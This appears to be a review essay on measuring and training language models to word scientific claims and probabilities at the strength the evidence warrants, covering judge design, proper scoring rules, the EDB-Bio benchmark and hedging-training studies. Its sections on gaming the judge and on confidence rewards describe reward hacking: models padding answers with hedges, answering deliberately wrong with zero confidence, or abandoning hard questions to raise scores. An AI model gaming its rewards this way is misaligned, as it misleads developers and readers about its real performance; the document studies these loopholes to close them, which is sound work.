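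The human labels in Fu and colleagues' experiment were "moderate" and "weak". When three models could also choose "uncertain" or "insufficient evidence", their average F1 against the human labels fell from 0.53 to 0.22, partly because the extra labels could never match. When the researchers merged the extra labels into "weak" afterwards, Claude Sonnet's best result rose to 0.65, above the 0.56 it got from a two-way choice. GPT-4o and Gemini Flash showed no such gain. Finer labels can therefore hold useful information, but experts and models need to use the same set.

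### Weighting the two kinds of error

How heavily to weight optimistic errors against pessimistic ones depends on what someone might do with the answer. Wrongly calling a drug safe could expose a child to harm, and wrongly dismissing streptokinase could lead to a heart patient's death, so no single ratio suits both cases. Equal weights are a reasonable default, provided testers also publish separate counts of the two kinds of error. Readers can then apply their own weights and see whether a model makes one kind more often.

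Some scoring weights are implicit in the judge's instructions. The judge's prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026) includes the instruction "when in doubt, label the sentence as not faithful". That may suit a search for unsupported claims, but in training it would encourage a model to say less.

Core claims also differ in importance. For most readers, the finding that dulaglutide controlled blood sugar matters more than the BMI result. Fox and colleagues found that two models grading the importance of medical details agreed barely more often than chance would predict, with a kappa (a chance-corrected agreement score) of 0.18. A different pair of models, given a written rubric, reached 0.66. The change of models may account for part of the improvement, but testers should still write down what makes a claim important before they see any answers.

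### Ways to game the judge

A model in training will learn whatever raises its score, including tricks that don't improve its answers. *EditPropBench* (2026), a test of how well models update scientific manuscripts, guards against this by first scoring deliberately bad outputs, such as an empty document, an unchanged one, one cut short, and one changed only by adding hedges. If any of these scores well, the scoring method has a loophole.

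A test of research answers needs similar dummy answers. One could add "may" to every sentence. To score it properly, the judge has to distinguish claims that needed a hedge from those that didn't. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) includes such a check, recording whether a retreat falls on a supported, overstated or interpretive claim. Another dummy could state the core correctly and then contradict it, which would earn full coverage if the judge checked each claim in isolation. A third could list every plausible finding to raise its chance of including the core.

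A model could also improve its score by changing only its wording. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) reports that scores from all six measures it tested changed to some extent when the wording changed but the meaning didn't. In the data that James and colleagues used to score overstatement, claims with higher scores contained more words like "guaranteed" and "completely", so a model could learn to avoid those words while still exaggerating.

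Using a judge from another developer may help. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a GPT judge may miss the errors that GPT models typically make. Testers could also adapt Gharsallah and colleagues' method by starting from a precise answer and making it worse step by step in two series. One series would increasingly overstate the finding by dropping the 26-week limit, then dropping the comparison with placebo, then adding "safe". The other would increasingly understate it by adding "may", then omitting the size of the effect, then denying the benefit. A judge that can't rank the answers within each series correctly isn't ready to be used in training a model.

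### Where the reference answers come from

Expert labels are the most direct reference for a single study, because experts can read the whole paper and decide which claims it supports. But they are slow to produce. The doctors in Jung and colleagues' study took about six minutes per fact, and a single answer can contain dozens of facts.

Experts' summaries are less reliable than labels tied to the source. Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections and found that every note had at least one material discrepancy with the transcript. In one, "i think you've got a little contusion" had become a definite diagnosis. A model that kept the doctor's uncertainty would have lost marks if it were scored against that note.

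Systematic reviews are good references for questions that several studies address. Jung and colleagues cite earlier research showing that most Cochrane conclusions remain stable over time. Their scoring method gave the reviews' own conclusions 0.95 out of 1, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411 without access to the reviews, so scoring noise can explain little of the model's shortfall. But a review is a poor reference for a question about one trial, because a model could describe that trial perfectly and still differ from the review's combined result.

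Later replications provide evidence about whether a claim is true, not whether the original study warranted it, so scoring answers against them can reward a lucky guess. A failed replication can also penalize an answer that the original evidence supported, particularly if the replication was small or enrolled different patients.

Replications are more useful for checking the experts. If claims that experts label "well supported" hold up no more often than those they label "weak", the labels don't measure the strength of the evidence. This check needs many claims, since any one could fail to replicate by chance. It also needs a fair choice of studies, because researchers may prefer to replicate results they already doubt.

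## Training a model to put the right probability on a hypothesis

An experimental result the model hasn't seen can also serve as a reference answer. A developer asks the model how likely the experiment is to support a hypothesis, then scores its answer against the result. Nobody has to judge how strong a hedge is, and the model loses marks for being too doubtful as well as for being too sure.

### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

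The Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability *p* and the outcome θ, which is 1 if the experiment supports the hypothesis and 0 if it doesn't:

penalty = (*p* − θ)²

Suppose the true chance of support is *q*. The penalty is (1 − *p*)² with probability *q* and *p*² with probability 1 − *q*, so on average it is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The forecast has no effect on the first part of the result. The second part is zero when *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise, so the lowest average penalty goes to the forecaster who states the true chance. If that chance is 0.7:

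| Stated probability | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average penalty | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the forecaster reports its true belief. Some penalties that look reasonable aren't proper. If the penalty were the absolute difference between *p* and θ, its average here would be 0.7 − 0.4*p*, which is lowest at *p* = 1. A model trained on that penalty would learn to report a 70% chance as a certainty.

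### One hypothesis and its hidden experiment

Igoe, Grand and colleagues applied proper scoring to biology in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*. Their benchmark, EDB-Bio, has 96,000 training episodes, divided equally between three kinds of data:

| Data | Hypothesis | What counts as support |
|---|---|---|
| Tahoe-100M: drugs tested on cancer cells | A drug raises (or lowers) a gene's activity in one type of cell | A significant change in that direction, above a minimum size |
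| DepMap: genes switched off in cancer cells | One type of cell needs a gene in order to grow | Growth falls past a set threshold |
| GWAS Catalog: genetic variants and human traits | A variant raises (or lowers) a trait | A study finds the link in that direction, with a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸ |

In each episode, the model gets a hypothesis and up to 16 results from other experiments. Some are closely related to the hypothesis, and others are deliberately irrelevant. The model gives the probability that a hidden experiment supports the hypothesis.

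One hypothesis was that the drug belumosudil lowers the activity of a gene called SGMS2 in a line of bowel cancer cells. Of the seven results the model saw, two showed belumosudil raising the gene's activity in other cell lines, by about 78% and 11%. The other five were inconclusive, including one in which a different drug had no clear effect in the target cells. The model reasoned that belumosudil probably raises the gene's activity, and gave the hypothesis a probability of 0.20. In the hidden experiment, belumosudil raised the activity by about 47%, so the hypothesis failed and the penalty was 0.20², or 0.04.

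### Good rankings with badly placed probabilities

Igoe and colleagues trained three versions of the open model Qwen3-30B and called them Ibis0. Two write out a probability, one immediately and one after reasoning, and learned from rewards based on the Brier score. The third is a classifier that outputs a number directly and learned from the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule.

In the table, "ranking" is the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a supported hypothesis than to an unsupported one. "Calibration error" is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the hypotheses were supported.

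| Model | Brier score | Ranking | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Qwen3, no reasoning | 0.334 | 0.661 | 0.310 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.737 | 0.260 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.752 | 0.239 |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | 0.193 | 0.773 | 0.032 |
| Ibis0, reasoning | 0.207 | 0.733 | 0.033 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 0.820 | 0.066 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 could tell more likely hypotheses from less likely ones, but their Brier scores were slightly worse than if they had always answered 0.5. Their probabilities were too low on average.

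The design of the benchmark may explain part of this. Igoe and colleagues arranged for half of the hypotheses in each domain to have support. In the full data, only about 9% of the drug measurements show a significant change, and cells depend on a gene in 9.7% of the DepMap pairs. A model that had learned these rates would reasonably start from a low probability. The GWAS Catalog, by contrast, mostly lists links that studies have confirmed, and both models got their best scores there (0.202 for Claude Opus 5). But telling models to start from 0.5 improved their calibration only modestly and made their rankings worse, so the benchmark's design can't be the whole explanation.

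A simple correction worked much better. For each model and domain, Igoe and colleagues fitted two numbers, *a* and *b*, on half of the test episodes and used them to adjust the probabilities in the other half:

log-odds(corrected) = *a* × log-odds(stated) + *b*

This correction brought Claude Opus 5 down to 0.200 and GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.206. With it, Ibis0 without reasoning scored 0.192 and the classifier 0.171. So most of the advantage of the versions that write out a probability came from putting their probabilities on the right scale, while the classifier had also learned to rank hypotheses better. The correction needs known outcomes from the same field, which a new research question may not have.

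The genetics test is weaker evidence that the classifier is skilled at weighing results. It gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.729 before it saw any results, and seeing 16 results added only 0.050. Igoe and colleagues attribute the high starting probability to neighbouring genetic variants that people tend to inherit together, so a variant in the training set can reveal the answer for one in the test set. In DepMap, the classifier started near 0.5, and the results added 0.181.

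### How far one result should move a belief

To measure the effect of each result, Igoe and colleagues asked for a probability with no evidence, then with one result, then with two, and so on. They measured each change as a weight of evidence in decibans, a unit from Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good:

weight = 10 × log₁₀(odds after / odds before)

If a result moves a model's probability for a hypothesis from 50% to 80%, the odds go from 1 to 4, so the weight is 10 × log₁₀ 4, or about 6 decibans. A move from 20% to 50% also multiplies the odds by 4 and has the same weight. Comparing weights therefore shows which of two models updated more strongly on a result, even if they started with different probabilities.

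If a model's updates are the right size, hypotheses it has just raised by 6 decibans should have odds of support 6 decibans higher than those of hypotheses that started at a similar probability and hardly moved. All the models overreacted by this test. For Qwen3 without reasoning, the odds of support rose by only 0.13 decibans for each deciban of update, so when it moved from 50% to 80%, a move to about 55% would have been justified. The frontier models did better. Ibis0 without reasoning reached 0.89, close to the ideal of 1, and the classifier reached 0.41 despite having the best Brier score.

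These figures probably exaggerate how much every model except the classifier overreacts. The others can give slightly different probabilities when asked the same thing twice, and some of that noise counts as updating. The 0.89 also leaves out the 68% of cases in which Ibis0 didn't change its answer.

The models also weighted results differently from experts. For the drug data, biologists ranked results for the same drug in other cells highest, followed by results for drugs with the same mechanism, results for other drugs in the same cells, broad summaries of the drug's effects across all genes, and unrelated results. Every model gave too little weight to drugs with the same mechanism, and every model except Ibis0 gave too much to the broad summaries. In genetics, every model gave too much weight to the same variant's links with other traits.

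Some of these disagreements may come from errors in the ranking. In the belumosudil episode, the benchmark labelled the malaria drug artesunate as having the "same mechanism", but the two drugs shared only the broad category "inhibitor/antagonist". Ibis0 questioned the label in its reasoning. If many of the labels are this loose, it is sensible to give those results less weight.

Well-calibrated beliefs can also help a researcher choose the next experiment. Igoe and colleagues used the classifier to estimate how much each available experiment would reduce its uncertainty, and picked the one with the largest estimated reduction. The first experiment chosen this way gave about 2.5 times as much information as one that a frontier model picked directly. But they measured information with the same classifier that chose the experiments, which favours their method. The method's lead over Claude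 Opus 5 was slight when they measured how much probability the chosen experiments put on the correct answer. Ibis0 was also no better than the other models when asked to pick an experiment directly.

### What carried over to an unseen field

If training teaches a general skill of judging evidence, it should help in a field the model didn't train on. Igoe and colleagues tested this by training the classifier on two domains and testing it on the third. They then split the Brier score into parts. When half of the hypotheses have support, it is approximately

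Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + 0.25

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the actual rates of support. Resolution measures how much the rate of support differs between hypotheses rated likely and those rated unlikely. A model that always answers 0.5 scores zero on both.

The last two columns show how much of the improvement from training on all three domains remained when the classifier had not been trained on the domain being tested.

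| Unseen domain | Brier, untrained Qwen3 | Brier, trained on the other two | Brier, trained on all three | Calibration gain kept | Resolution gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 0.363 | 0.254 | 0.206 | 86% | 10% |
| Gene dependency | 0.286 | 0.234 | 0.171 | 64% | 0% |
| Genetics | 0.351 | 0.299 | 0.154 | 58% | −7% |

In a field it hadn't been trained on, the classifier kept most of its gain in calibration but almost none of its gain in resolution, and the 10% for drugs could be due to chance. It was no better than untrained Qwen3 at separating good hypotheses from bad ones. Always answering 0.5 would have done about as well on the drug data and clearly better on genetics.

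Half the hypotheses in every domain were supported, so a model could improve its calibration in the unseen domain just by learning to keep its probabilities around 0.5. Igoe and colleagues say this balance may account for the transfer in calibration. A stricter test would use a field where only 10% of hypotheses have support. A model that had learned only to stay near 0.5 would do badly there, because always answering 0.5 would still score 0.25, while always answering 0.1 would score 0.09.

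There is no good evidence yet that this training produces a general ability to judge scientific evidence. It is too early to rule it out, though, because the test covered one type of model, trained on only two fields at a time, and excluded the versions that write out a probability. For now, a developer who wants good forecasts in immunology will probably need to train on outcomes from immunology.

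### Rewards for confidence in a model's own answers

Most research on training confidence deals with a model's confidence in its own answers. Because the model chooses those answers, this setup has a loophole that EDB-Bio doesn't. If the reward depends only on calibration, the model can give an answer it knows is wrong, state 0% confidence, and get a perfect score.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoid this by also rewarding correctness. With *y* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* for the stated confidence, their reward is

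reward = *y* − (*c* − *y*)²

If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model reports *p* as its confidence, the average reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². This increases with *p*, so the model does best by giving its most probable answer and reporting its actual confidence. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward by averaging over hypothetical users who accept different levels of risk.

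The balance between the two terms matters. Suppose the model's best answer to a hard question has a 30% chance of being right:

| Reward | Best answer, 30% confidence | Deliberately wrong answer, 0% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Brier term only | −0.21 | 0 |
| Correctness plus Brier term | 0.09 | 0 |
| Correctness plus twice the Brier term | −0.12 | 0 |

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that models exploit such rewards. With the Brier term alone, a model with 3 billion parameters got at most 0.03% of questions right in any of the four datasets. In one dataset, accuracy on the hardest questions was 21.0% under a reward for correctness alone, but 9.6% when the Brier term was doubled. Accuracy on the easiest questions fell less, from 62.7% to 53.0%. The model had learned to give up on the questions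 it was least likely to get right. With the balanced reward, accuracy stayed close to its original level. Doubling the Brier term did little harm in another dataset, so developers who test a flawed reward on only one dataset may miss the flaw.

A proper reward can still penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence. One of Tan and colleagues' rewards gives *c* for a right answer and *c* + ln(1 − *c*) for a wrong one, where *c* is the model's stated confidence. If the true chance of being right is 0.7, reporting 0.7 earns the highest expected reward. Saying 0.9 lowers the expected reward by about 0.13, while saying 0.5 lowers it by about 0.05. Under the Brier score, either would lower it by 0.04. Rewards that penalised overconfidence more heavily generally produced less overconfident models, so a developer could use one where false assurance is the greater danger. But on the easiest questions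 in one mathematics dataset, accuracy was 33% under the reward above, compared with 53% under the reward for correctness alone.

The training algorithm can also cancel the effect of a good reward. In GRPO, a popular method, the model answers the same question several times, and the algorithm reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. It also divides each answer's distance from the average by the spread of scores in the group. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that this division makes models overconfident when outcomes involve chance. If most of a model's forecasts are above 0.5, their scores vary more when the event fails to happen, so dividing by the spread shrinks the penalty for overconfidence.

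In their simulation, the model learned to give 0.99 to any event with a true probability above 0.5. On real gene-switching experiments, the calibration error was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. Accuracy was almost the same (67% and 68%), so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. Igoe and colleagues left the division out when they trained Ibis0.

Training a model's confidence in its own answers also carries over only partly to new kinds of question. Damani and colleagues' reward reduced calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 on the kind of question used in training. On six unfamiliar datasets the error was 0.21, much better than the 0.46 from rewarding correctness alone, but still large. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) reports that one method's advantage disappeared when the questions changed from trivia to biomedicine.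 In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), signals of confidence inside the model did not transfer reliably between factual recall, logic and mathematics.

Broader training may help. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) trained a separate program on seven pooled datasets to estimate whether an AI agent had succeeded. On an eighth, unseen dataset, its calibration error was 0.118, compared with 0.142 for the best version trained directly on that dataset. This is the most encouraging evidence that a general skill can be learned, but it concerns calibration, which was also the part that transferred in EDB-Bio.

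### Why a calibrated number is not yet a well-worded claim

EDB-Bio supplies a hypothesis that already specifies the drug, gene, cell line and threshold, but a model answering a question about research has to choose the claim itself. Damani and colleagues' reward would give nearly 1 to "Dulaglutide has some effect on the body", which is almost certainly true, but an average of 0.81 to a precise and useful claim with a 90% chance of being true. Like the penalty-only score for the dulaglutide answers, this reward would need an added term for coverage of the defensible core.

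Readers also can't tell from a low probability what the evidence shows. Among the hypotheses that EDB-Bio counts as unsupported, about 67% in the drug data and 85% in the other two domains had an inconclusive result or one that fell short of the threshold. The rest had a result in the opposite direction. A model could correctly give a hypothesis a 10% chance of support and then write "the drug has no effect on this gene", which would be a pessimistic extrapolation.

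A probability of 0.5 is just as ambiguous, since it could mean that there is no relevant evidence or that several good studies conflict. The number also leaves out how large an effect is and whom it applies to. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that belief in the ordinary sense is richer than a single probability. They gave the models tidy summaries of each experiment, so their results don't show how well Ibis0 would handle papers whose authors spin the findings.

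Training a model on its final probability doesn't directly improve the wording around it either. Ibis0's reward depended only on that probability, so the model could have called the evidence "conclusive" or "worthless" in its reasoning without changing the reward. To improve the wording, developers have to measure it separately, as *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) does, and include it in training.

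## Training a model to word a claim at the right strength

Two teams have trained models to choose hedges that match their confidence. Ordinary post-training seems to make models leave hedges out, and both teams were trying to correct this.

### Why post-training may favour bold wording

Many developers post-train language models with a reward model, a program that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new ones. If those people dislike hedges, training with the reward model can teach the language model to avoid them.

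Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, had a reward model from the OpenAssistant project score the opening words of replies to questions about capital cities. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's" scored 0.82, and doubtful ones such as "Perhaps it's" scored −1.86. The replies stopped before naming a city, so the lower scores for doubt could not depend on whether the doubt was justified.

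They also examined four datasets that the reward model had learned from. Phrases expressing doubt appeared in 5.02% of the rejected answers and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected answers (2.95% and 2.72%). These figures suggest that raters prefer plain statements to either kind of phrase, whereas *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters reward a confident tone.

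The differences are small, and raters may have rejected some hedged answers for being wrong rather than for being hedged. When Zhou and colleagues tested nine language models on exam questions, 32% of the doubtfully worded answers were right, compared with 53% of the emphatically worded ones.

Even a preference for plain statements can cause problems, because readers take them as confident, so a model can learn to sound sure just by dropping its hedges. In an experiment with 25 people, participants relied on statements with plain openings as often as on those with emphatic openings, nearly 90% of the time.

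Overconfident and underconfident wording both hurt the decisions of people who used an AI helper for 50 trivia questions. Among the first 20 questions, one group got five wrong answers worded confidently, and another got five right answers worded doubtfully. The group given doubtful answers did worse during those 20 questions, making good decisions 66% of the time compared with 76%. It recovered fully afterwards, reaching 98%, while the group given confident wrong answers reached only 86%. Each group had only about 25 people, but the result suggests that overconfidence does more lasting damage.

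The best evidence that post-training is responsible comes from comparing models before and after it. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, models used doubtful phrases more often than emphatic ones before training on human preferences, and less often afterwards. This is close to the direct test that Belem and colleagues couldn't run, although it used exam questions rather than rewrites of research findings. The models date from 2023 or earlier, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the reward-model test on a current reward model.

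Rewarding correct answers can also discourage doubt. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns nothing, a model should always guess. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) adds a penalty of λ points for a wrong answer and leaves "I don't know" at zero. For a model with probability *p* of being right, answering is worthwhile only if

*p* − λ(1 − *p*) > 0, which means *p* > λ/(1 + λ)

With λ = 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% confident, and with λ = 100, when it is more than 99% confident. This teaches a model when to stay silent, but most research findings should be stated with some qualification rather than left out or asserted flatly.

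### What a model's hedges mean before special training

A model's hedges could be informative even if it didn't use them as people do. If it wrote "perhaps" whenever it was 80% confident and "probably" whenever it was 40% confident, readers could learn what each word meant. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether models use hedges this consistently.

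To estimate a model's confidence in a sentence, they had it answer the same question repeatedly and counted how many of the new answers contradicted the sentence. If 5 out of 20 did, the model's confidence was 1 − 5/20, or 0.75. They then averaged the model's confidence in the sentences that contained a particular hedge, for 13 models and 11 sets of questions.

Within one set of questions, the average confidence for a hedge predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with a typical error of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. On a different set, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. Even a low error can be misleading, because a model that used all its hedges interchangeably could get one. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest error between sets, but its average confidence also varied little from hedge to hedge. If the mean across its hedges was 0.80, most hedges would have been within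 about 0.06 of it.

Liu and Cohan also checked whether models ranked their hedges in the same order from one set of questions to the next. They measured this with a correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They calculated it first with "no hedge" counted as one of the hedges, then without it.

| Model | Including "no hedge" | Hedges only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
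| Qwen3 32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |

For four of these five models, much of the apparent consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When one of those four writes "may" in one answer and "probably" in another, it isn't necessarily more confident the second time.

Telling the models in the prompt that they were good at sensing their own uncertainty made their hedges even more alike, cutting the hedges' relative spread from 0.22 to 0.15 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.29 to 0.13 in Llama 3.1 8B. Larger models used their hedges more consistently but distinguished between them less.

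### Fine-tuning on the model's own consistency

Fine-tuning is further training on example answers. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, made the examples from a model's own answers to 5,654 trivia questions:

1. The model answers each question ten times.
2. A program compares each answer with the other nine. The share that don't contradict it is the model's confidence in that answer.
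3. A table based on research into how people understand such words turns the confidence into a phrase. Above 0.90 it is "certain", from 0.55 to 0.70 "likely", from 0.40 to 0.55 "possible", and at 0.10 or below "impossible".
4. Another language model works the phrase into the answer, or a template adds it at the end.
5. The original model trains on the hedged answers.

Suppose six of the ten answers name Woody Allen as a film's director and the other four each name a different person. Four of the other nine answers contradict an "Allen" answer, so its confidence is 5/9, or 0.56, and the example reads "It is likely that Woody Allen directed it." All nine other answers contradict each of the remaining four, so those examples use the word "impossible". Training includes both kinds of example, which helps the model keep producing each name about as often as before.

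The team scored each claim as 1 minus the gap between the model's confidence and how sure the wording sounded to GPT-5. They then averaged across levels of confidence, so common levels didn't dominate. A model whose wording has no relation to its confidence scores about 0.5. The table gives the results on trivia questions the models hadn't trained on.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt asking for uncertainty | Trained, phrase worked in | Trained, phrase at end |
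|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

For OLMo 2 13B, the average gap between wording and confidence fell from 0.48 to 0.22 when the phrase was part of the answer. The improvement carried over to two other trivia collections, with scores of 0.76 and 0.77. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points across the three collections. A different set of phrases scored slightly higher, at 0.80, so the method doesn't depend on one list.

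However, the score misses a serious error, in which a model calls an answer impossible when it just doesn't know. After training, OLMo 2 13B called 54% of its own answers to the main trivia set "impossible" or "almost impossible", including "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us." A reader would think the model had grounds for ruling Michell out, but it had only guessed his name, and its other guesses contradicted that one. "I don't know who directed it" would have been accurate.

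This matters much more in medicine. A model that couldn't recall a trial's findings might write "It is almost impossible that this drug lowers blood sugar", a pessimistic claim based on no evidence. That sentence would score well because the model's confidence and the probability expressed by its wording are both near zero.

### Reinforcement learning with self-judgement

In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) used this method to train a model to put a confidence number after each sentence. With metacognitive feedback, the model also judges its own performance, and the accuracy of that judgement affects what it learns.

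The model first learns the format from examples with the confidence numbers filled in. It then trains on 2,000 trivia questions, half of them ones where it rated its own hedging as most accurate and half where it rated it as least accurate. For each question it writes 32 answers, and a judge checks them against each other to estimate the model's confidence in each sentence. The main reward is the average over sentences of

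1 − (*c* − *g*)²

where *c* is the confidence the model stated and *g* is the estimate from its other answers. This looks like the Brier score, but the target is the model's consistency and not the truth. It has a weight of 12 in the total. Correctness has a weight of 1, and so does a term that compares stated confidence with correctness. Further terms reward the right format.

The model then predicts what share of its numbers were within 0.1 of the estimates. For an answer whose main reward is above the group's average, the training multiplies the amount above average by 1 + *Z*, where

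*Z* = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

A perfect prediction doubles the boost, while the worst possible one leaves it unchanged. If two answers state confidence equally well, training therefore favours the one with the more accurate prediction.

Finally, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite replaces the numbers with suitable hedges. Because this step is separate, a developer can adapt the style to different readers without retraining. The table gives averages over ten sets of questions, using a refined version of the earlier score.

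| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: match | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | Qwen3 8B: match | Qwen3 8B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| Prompt about self-awareness | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| Fine-tuning on consistency | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning without self-judgement | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| With self-judgement, as numbers | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
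| With self-judgement, as words | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

The full method clearly did best, with an average gap of about 0.17. The gap was larger for Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.70) and GPT-5 (0.61), but those models answered far more questions correctly (78% and 69%), so someone who wants the right answer might still prefer them.

Self-judgement improved the match by "up to 63%" over ordinary reinforcement learning. The 63% is for Qwen3, which ordinary reinforcement learning had left slightly worse than before training. For Llama, which ordinary reinforcement learning had already improved a lot, self-judgement added 9%. The ordinary method also often produced gibberish, so self-judgement may help partly by making training more stable.

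Liu and colleagues emphasise that training on a single trivia dataset improved results on subjects ranging from mathematics to science exams. But the examples that taught the model the format included 200 questions from each of the ten datasets, along with the estimated confidences. Because the model had already had some practice with each kind of question, the improvement is weaker evidence of transfer than it first appears.

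Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both chose the hedges and rated how sure they sounded, so the scores for words may be slightly too high. Human evaluators preferred the new hedges to those from fine-tuning at least 95% of the time, finding them more varied, natural and helpful. They weren't asked how likely each claim was to be true, which would have shown whether they understood the hedges as intended.

Fine-tuning on consistency lowered Qwen3's accuracy by 17 points here, compared with at most 3.6 points for OLMo 2 13B in the original study. The two studies used different models and tests, so a developer would need to check how much accuracy falls for each new model.

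### A consistent answer can still misreport a study

Suppose a model calls dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people in all ten of its answers. No answer contradicts another, so the model's confidence is 1, and fine-tuning would teach it to write that the drug is *certainly* effective and safe. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't stop a model from being "confidently wrong". The second method does reward correctness, but it gives correctness little weight and checks answers against a trivia answer key rather than evidence.

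A correct model has a problem too, because it needs to express two kinds of uncertainty. One is about whether it remembers or understands the studies correctly, and the other is about what the studies can show. These invented answers keep them apart:

| | The model gives the same account every time | The model's accounts vary |
|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence | "The drug lowers blood sugar." | "Trials found a clear fall in blood sugar, but I may have the size wrong." |
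| Weak evidence | "The drug may lower blood sugar. The only two trials were small." | "I'm not sure what the trials found, and they were small." |

A model could correctly give the bottom-left answer every time, because the hedge describes the evidence. The rewriting step in the second method would probably distort that answer, because the rewriting model follows an instruction to remove any uncertainty already in a sentence before adding a hedge for the stated confidence. With a confidence of 0.98, "The drug may lower blood sugar" could become "The drug almost certainly lowers blood sugar", a much stronger claim than the trials support.

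When a model answers from memory, it is still useful for its hedges to reflect how consistent its answers are. If it gives a different figure for the fall in blood sugar each time it is asked, readers should know that the figure is unreliable. But this kind of training must not change the hedges that describe the evidence, and neither team tested whether it does.

### What training on the evidence would need

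Training a model to match its claims about research to the strength of the evidence appears to remain a proposal. Peters and Chin-Yee measured overgeneralisation but did not try to reduce it through training. James and colleagues trained models to score claims for overstatement, not to write them.

Cost may be one reason, since consistency training uses the model's own answers as the target and needs no human labels. Doctors in Jung and colleagues' study needed six minutes to check each fact. At that rate, one doctor would need 800 hours to check four core claims for each of 2,000 training examples. A large developer could afford that, but it is a lot for a university team. Systematic reviews that use GRADE might be a cheaper source of labels, since they already match wording to certainty.

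The simplest approach would be to fine-tune the model on pairs, each containing a finding and a rewrite that is equally strong. A developer could train only on rewrites that pass the kind of certainty check Belem and colleagues suggest. Many of the findings should be firm, or the model might learn to add "may" to every scientific claim.

Preference pairs could teach the difference more directly. Each pair would offer two answers that differ only in strength, and the right choice would depend on the evidence. For example:

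| Evidence on the change in blood sugar | Better answer | Worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Large trial: a fall of 1.0 to 1.4 points | "The drug lowers blood sugar" | "The drug may lower blood sugar" |
| Small trial: anything from a rise of 0.3 to a fall of 1.5 | "The drug may lower blood sugar" | "The drug lowers blood sugar" |
| The same small trial | "The drug may lower blood sugar" | "The drug has little or no effect" |
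| Large trial: between a rise of 0.1 and a fall of 0.1 | "The drug has little or no effect" | "The drug may lower blood sugar" |

A reward model that judged only by the wording would be right half the time, because each choice has an opposite elsewhere in the table. It would have to use the trial evidence to do better. Zhou and colleagues suggest a blunter fix: swapping the labels on some existing preference data so that hedged answers win more often. They warn that this could introduce new biases, and an obvious one would be a preference for hedges regardless of the evidence.

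A third option is a reward that compares each output with its source. If *d* is a judge's rating of the change in certainty, from −2 (clearly weaker) to 2 (clearly stronger), a simple version is

reward = 1 − |*d*|/2

The absolute value stops the model from learning to weaken everything, and scoring each answer separately stops opposite errors from cancelling out.

Belem and colleagues' judge could provide *d*, but they validated it only for comparing two versions of the same claim and say that other uses would need separate tests. A model in training could easily produce a different claim, for example by replacing a precise finding with a vaguer one stated just as firmly. The reward would therefore need a separate term for how much of the defensible core the model covers. If the source exaggerates, the comparison has to be with a version that experts have corrected using the study's data.

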